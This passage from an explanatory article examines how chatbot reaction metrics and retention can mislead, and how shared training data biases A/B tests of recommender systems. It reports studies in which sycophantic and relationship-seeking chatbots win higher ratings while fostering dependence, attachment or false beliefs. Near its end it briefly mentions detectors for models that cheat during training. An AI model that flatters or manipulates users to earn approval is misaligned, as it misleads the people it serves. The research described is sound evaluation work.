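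Reactions are also linked to retention. Han and colleagues looked at whether new users were still active 8 to 14 days after their first day. Users whose first-day heart ratio was 10 percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of remaining active. The odds were 5% higher for thumbs-up and 7% lower for thumbs-down. The analysis controlled for how many prompts people sent on the first day and how often they generated images.

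This is a reasonable basis for choosing hearts over another reaction, but it doesn't show that training for hearts keeps users. People who already like a chatbot will both give hearts and come back. The link is also small. A 28% increase from a base of 0.1% is only 0.028 percentage points. If the ratio means hearts per reply, and if the whole association were causal, that increase would raise the odds of staying by about 0.02%. If 40% of new users normally stay, an A/B test would need more than a billion users per arm to detect the change. Han and colleagues report no retention results for the three arms.

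### Outcomes that could serve as a check

HH did well on daily return, so a chatbot can bring people back for reasons that don't benefit them. This makes retention an unreliable check on a reaction metric, even though retention takes longer to observe and matters to the company.

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) shows how enjoyment and attachment can diverge. The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of five versions of a chatbot, ranging from cold and formal to strongly relationship-seeking, to talk with every weekday for four weeks. They set how relationship-seeking each version was by adjusting the model's internal activations, so they didn't need to train each one separately. In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging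 than the relationship-avoiding ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the difference was 4 points.

Attachment, by contrast, grew over the month. Participants with a relationship-seeking version felt sadder when conversations ended than other participants did, and the gap widened with time. They also became more inclined to seek AI companionship in the future, although four weeks of use brought no discernible benefit to their psychological or social health. Testers who relied on first impressions would have overestimated the lasting appeal of these versions, and those who relied on return visits could have mistaken attachment for benefit.

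Some effects occur outside the chat, where reaction buttons don't record them. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated a sycophantic model's answers about 9% higher in quality. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) describes a three-week experiment with 1,364 people. Those who discussed personal matters with a sycophantic chatbot became nearly as inclined to seek advice from AI as from friends and family. The gap was 0.37 points smaller, on a seven-point scale, than with a neutral chatbot.

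Users can also approve of a conversation that misleads them. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined ratings of conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. Conversations that risked distorting a user's beliefs, values or actions received a higher share of thumbs-up than average, as did those in which users appeared to have adopted false beliefs. Ratings were much lower where users had acted on the chatbot's advice and often said they regretted it. The study compared different conversations, not two answers to the same user, but its results suggest that ratings can reflect harm once the user has noticed it.

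A delayed question could catch more of that regret. A company could ask a random sample of users a week later whether they had followed the advice and whether they were glad they had. If 10% regret it in one arm and 12% in the other, about 3,800 answers per arm are enough to detect the difference, and a product with millions of users can easily collect that many. On some tasks, independent evidence can replace opinion. Reviewers can check factual claims against reliable sources, and a programmer's company can see whether code is still in use a month later. For faults that someone already suspects, such as flattery or premature farewells, people can label replies without knowing which arm produced them.

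OpenAI said in its first statement that it planned to weight long-term satisfaction heavily in the feedback it collects. Long-term satisfaction is probably a better target than an immediate thumbs-up, but once used for training, it could no longer serve as an independent check.

The check should also cover everyone assigned to an arm, including people who stopped using the chatbot. Fortune (2026) reported that only 0.1% of ChatGPT users still used GPT-4o every day when OpenAI announced its retirement, and that some of them protested. Those remaining users would have rated GPT-4o highly in a satisfaction survey, because most of the people who preferred something else had already left.

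## Can the arms affect each other through shared training data?

Meta's three chatbots had finished training before users talked to them, but many recommender systems keep training on users' recent clicks and views while a test runs. The test's arms can then influence each other through this shared data, even if their users never interact.

An ordinary A/B test assumes that one user's outcome doesn't depend on which version other users get, which is part of the *stable unit treatment value assumption*. *A Common Misassumption in Online Experiments with Machine Learning Models* (Jeunen, 2023) repeats a classic example from farming. If rain washes fertiliser from a treated plot onto its untreated neighbour, the difference between the two crops no longer measures the fertiliser's effect. Platforms break the assumption in a similar way when they train both arms' models on the combined clicks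 from both arms. Each arm's recommendations then depend partly on what the other arm showed its users. *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms* (Brennan, Lin and colleagues, 2023) calls the resulting error *symbiosis bias*.

### A penalty on exploration

Suppose a recommender chooses between two items that users click with probability 0.5 and 0.6, and has to estimate these probabilities from clicks. In arm A, the recommender *explores* by picking an item at random 10% of the time. Otherwise, it shows the item with the higher click rate so far. Once it has found the better item, it averages 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.55 = 0.595 clicks per user.

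In arm B, a penalty on random choices has stopped the learner from exploring, so it always shows the item with the better record. After an unlucky start, it can get stuck on the worse item permanently because it collects no more data on the other one. If this happens 30% of the time, its average reward is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.57.

| Clicks per user | A: explores | B: exploration penalised away |
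|---|---|---|
| Serving everyone alone | 0.595 | 0.57 |
| In a test with pooled data | 0.595 | 0.60 |

When the arms pool their training data, arm A's random choices keep supplying clicks on both items, so arm B always identifies the better one. In the test, the penalty appears to increase clicks by 0.005 per user. After the penalty is launched to everyone, no users are shown random choices, and once new items appear, the penalty reduces clicks by 0.025 per user.

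A sweep would err in the same direction. A learner that explores a fraction e of the time earns 0.60 − 0.05e, so as long as some arm explores, the arm that explores least scores highest in the pooled test. But removing all exploration is an actual improvement only over a learner that explores more than 60% of the time.

Jeunen simulated five learners choosing among 11 items over two million rounds. When the learners trained on pooled data, those that always chose the item with the best estimate did very well. Thompson sampling, which explores more when it is less certain, did poorly, and a learner that sometimes chose at random came last. When each learner trained only on its own data, Thompson sampling came first and the learner that sometimes chose at random came second.

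Pooled data can also harm an arm. Suppose B's model has weather data and shows umbrella advertisements only when it rains, while A's model has no weather data. A's model learns from the shared log that umbrella advertisements get many clicks, and starts showing them on sunny days. *Confounding is a Pervasive Problem in Real World Recommender Systems* (2025) simulates a similar case, in which one policy uses information that the other lacks. Only the policy without the information performs worse. Keeping separate logs fixes the problem but leaves a smaller sample.

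In other cases the bias only shrinks a real effect, because the control arm picks up some of the treatment's benefit. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) expects any bias in its own field experiment to be of this kind. It argues that the spillover was small, partly because only 10% of users received the treatment. A small treatment group limits spillover into the control arm, but it also means the treatment arm's model is trained mostly on the control arm's data.

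### When the test picks the wrong winner

Li, Wang and Wang (2025), in *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing*, work out when symbiosis bias changes the decision as well as the size of the estimate. They study *bandit algorithms*, which repeatedly choose among options and see only the payoff of the chosen one. They measure performance by *regret*, the total payoff lost compared with always choosing the best option. They define the *global treatment effect* as the expected regret if one algorithm served every user, minus the expected regret if the other did.

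With 1,000 users in the example above, the penalised learner's regret is 30 clicks and the exploring learner's is 5, so the global treatment effect of the penalty is a loss of 25 clicks. A pooled test with 500 users in each arm measures regrets of 0 and 2.5, so the penalty appears to save 2.5 clicks. The two effects cover different numbers of users, so their sizes aren't directly comparable, but they should have the same sign.

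Whether a test with shared data gives a difference of the same sign as separate runs depends on why the worse algorithm is worse. If it explores too much, it still loses reward to the extra exploration when it shares data, and the test ranks the two correctly. An algorithm that explores too little learns from the other arm's exploration, so the test wrongly ranks it as better. Li and colleagues prove this for particular families of algorithms. The regret of an algorithm that never explores grows in proportion to the number of users when it runs alone. When it shares data with either of two standard exploring algorithms, its expected regret stays below a fixed limit however long the test runs, while the exploring algorithm's regret keeps growing. When both algorithms explore enough to learn, the one that explores more than it needs to does worse both alone and in the shared test.

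The proofs assume that all users have the same tastes. If a system trained a separate model for each user, other people's data would hardly matter, so the bias would mostly disappear.

### What changing the traffic share can reveal

Companies often launch a new algorithm in steps, giving it a growing share of users. Li and colleagues use this ramp-up as a check. If giving more traffic to the arm that looks better lowers the average outcome over all users, the test may have picked the wrong winner.

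The warning can come very late. In the two-item example, the average over all users is 0.5975 when the penalised learner has half the traffic and 0.5995 when it has 90%. It drops to 0.57 only when the exploring learner has gone or has too few users left to supply useful data. In a simulation by Li and colleagues, with two options that paid 0.8 and 0.2, total regret rose sharply only when the learner that never explores had about 96% of the traffic. Each simulated stage started with no data, whereas a live system would keep what it learned in earlier stages, which could delay the warning further. A seasonal fall in clicks could also trigger a false warning. The check takes little effort and is worth running, but the absence of a warning at a 50% share is weak evidence that there is no problem.

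In *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments*, Zheng and Zhao (2025) suggest comparing the measured *difference* between the arms at several traffic shares, including an even split. This comparison would miss the problem in the example, because the difference stays at 0.005 as long as the exploring arm supplies enough data.

Their method suits a different problem, in which the treatment arm is too small for the treatment to have its full effect. At the gaming platform Roblox, where Zheng and Zhao both work, tests of a new thumbnail format found no significant effect before launch, but later analyses found an improvement. Changes to ranking formulas showed small gains in tests and consistently larger ones after launch. Zheng and Zhao publish no figures for these cases, and comparisons before and after a launch can pick up the effects of other changes. Shared training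 data is also only one possible cause, since creators may have redesigned their thumbnails once the new format was everywhere.

### Giving each arm its own data

The direct remedy is to train each arm's model only on clicks from that arm. Guo, Naeff and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Online Bandit Exploration In Large-Scale Recommender System*, tried both arrangements in one live test on Meta's short videos. The treatment added an exploration bonus to each topic's score,

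γ × √(ln N / n)

where N is the number of recommendations a user has had, n is the number on that topic, and γ is a coefficient that works like a penalty coefficient with the sign reversed. For a user with 103 recommendations, a topic shown three times gets a bonus of 1.24γ, and one shown 100 times gets 0.22γ.

For three weeks both arms used a model trained on everyone's data. Plays rose in the treatment arm, but then the gain began to fade. For the next two weeks each arm had its own model, and the gain grew again, to around 0.5%. We would expect this if the control arm had been benefiting from the treatment's exploration. But the two phases ran one after the other, so we can't separate the effect of splitting the data from the effect of the extra time.

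In *Long-Term Value of Exploration*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2023) measured the effect of exploration data separately from the effect of exploring. On a video platform with billions of users, they collected separate logs from an exploring and a non-exploring system, using 5% of traffic. They trained a model on each log and then served both models through the same non-exploring system. Users were more satisfied with the model trained on the exploring system's data, and its lead kept growing over three months, so a short test would have underestimated the benefit.

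Separating the training data leaves each model with less to learn from, which makes the model worse and its results noisier. If the treatment has 5% of users and the control has 95%, the treatment's model is weakened far more than the control's. A company can avoid this imbalance by comparing the treatment with an equally small control group that has its own model, and leaving everyone else out of the analysis. Both models then have equally little data, but the comparison may still not predict the results of a full launch. Exploration sacrifices about as much reward per user in a small arm as in a large one, but it produces much less information in the small arm.

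Su and colleagues reduce this problem by splitting the videos as well as the users. If 5% of users explore 5% of the videos, each video gets about as much exploration as it would after a full launch. In such a test, reserving slots for new and little-seen videos led 119% more of them to gain over 100 positive reactions within a week of leaving the exploration scheme. But users in the test can see only a small part of the catalogue, which makes their recommendations worse in both arms.

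### Reweighting the shared data

*Weighted training*, which Nian Si first circulated in 2023, tries to correct the bias without discarding so much data. Si (2024), in *Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests*, trains an extra model, a classifier, to estimate the probability g(x) that a recommendation with features x came from the treatment arm. If the treatment has a share p of the traffic, each record gets two weights:

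weight in the treatment's training = g(x) / p

weight in the control's training = (1 − g(x)) / (1 − p)

Suppose the arms have equal traffic, and long videos make up 60% of the treatment's recommendations and 40% of the control's. Half the pooled records are then long videos, and each of these has a 60% chance of coming from the treatment. When the treatment's model is trained, long videos get a weight of 1.2 and short videos get 0.8, which restores the treatment's 60/40 mix. If both arms recommend the same things, every weight is 1 and both models use all the data. If they never recommend the same thing, each model uses only its own arm's data.

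Si simulated 100 tests of a small change in how a video platform ranks its recommendations, with 1.28 million users in each test. The table shows errors in the measured effect on the share of short videos, in percentage points. The bias is the average error, and the spread is the standard deviation across tests.

| Training method | Bias, 50% treated | Spread, 50% treated | Bias, 20% treated | Spread, 20% treated |
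|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled data | 1.8 | 0.2 | 1.7 | 0.2 |
| Separate data | −0.3 | 1.5 | −1.9 | 2.0 |
| Weighted training | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| No retraining during the test | 1.1 | 0.1 | 1.3 | 0.1 |

With 20% of users in the treatment arm, the typical error (combining bias and spread) was about 2.8 points with separate data, compared with 1.7 with pooled data.

The spread also causes false positives. Si ran tests in which the two arms were identical, where a standard significance test should find a difference 5% of the time. For the share of short videos, it found one in 94% of tests with separate data and 45% with weighted training, but only 4% with pooled data. Each arm is again a single training run, and the usual formula for standard errors ignores random variation between runs.

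Weighted training also depends on the classifier's accuracy. In the two-item example, when arm B has settled on the worse item, every click on the better item comes from arm A and should have a weight of exactly zero in B's training. If the classifier gives those clicks even a small weight, a learner that keeps a separate average for each item will eventually identify the better one, and the bias returns. Brennan and colleagues also doubt that platforms can easily estimate how likely each arm is to recommend each item.

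In *BAFF*, Oh, Youn and colleagues (2026) replace the weights with a filter for online advertising, where a model both chooses an advertisement and bids for the space to show it. They train each arm's model on a record from the other arm only if the two models agree about the advertisement and the bid, within a tolerance the experimenter sets. In simulations, they compared the trained policies with a reference policy trained on data from a world where its own arm had served everyone. The best filter kept about a fifth of the other arm's records. The KL divergence from the reference was 1.6 times as large with separate data as with this filter, and 13 times as large with full sharing.

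Their live test is much less conclusive. They first gave one model all the traffic for two days to create a reference free of interference. They later compared it with four other models for three days, on one advertiser's campaign. The cost per click, in local currency, was 19.6 for the reference, 20.0 and 24.9 for the two filtered models, 10.7 for the model trained on separate data, and 9.7 for the model trained on fully shared data. But this ranking could easily be chance, because the 95% interval for one of the filtered models ran from 10.8 to 131.5 and most of the other intervals overlapped widely.

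### Separating the arms by region

A company can also assign whole countries to an arm, on the theory that a model learns little about viewers in Brazil from viewers in Japan. In Brennan and colleagues' model, the remaining bias depends on how much the system learns about one group from another group's data. They looked for this kind of leak in a test that promoted recently published content on a large commercial recommender, but only in some countries. People in the control countries also engaged more with recent content if their viewing habits overlapped more with those of the treated countries. This fits a leak through shared training data, though they acknowledge that their before-and-after analysis isn't rigorous proof.

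Randomizing by region reduces precision because a test with 40 countries has only 40 units, however many people live in them. In simulations with 100 users and 1,000 items, grouping similar users removed less bias than separating the data did, and gave wider confidence intervals. However, each model still trained on all the data, so grouping did not add the opposite bias that comes from training on less. Grouping is therefore most attractive when the groups are distinct and the models need a lot of data.

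### When the arms stay independent

The problem doesn't arise when the policies are frozen and no longer learn from any data, as is usual in live tests of finished chatbots. It also doesn't arise in most penalty experiments on language models, because each run trains on its own answers and a fixed evaluator scores them.

Jeunen points out that two frozen policies can still affect each other through their inputs. For example, if both rank videos partly by number of likes and one arm makes a video popular, the other arm will start to recommend it too.

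Freezing also changes what the test measures. The test fairly compares two frozen policies, but after launch the models would resume learning from their own recommendations. In Si's simulations, a test without retraining had a bias of 1.1 to 1.3 points as an estimate of what would happen after launch.

In a penalty sweep, the arms are most likely to affect each other through the evaluator. Suppose a team retrains its cheating detector every week on examples from all the arms. The arm with no penalty produces the most cheats, and training on these helps the detector catch tricks it would otherwise have missed in the penalised arms. The penalty then looks more effective than it would be if every run used it. The team can prevent this by keeping the detector fixed until the sweep ends, or by retraining a separate copy for each arm using only that arm's answers.
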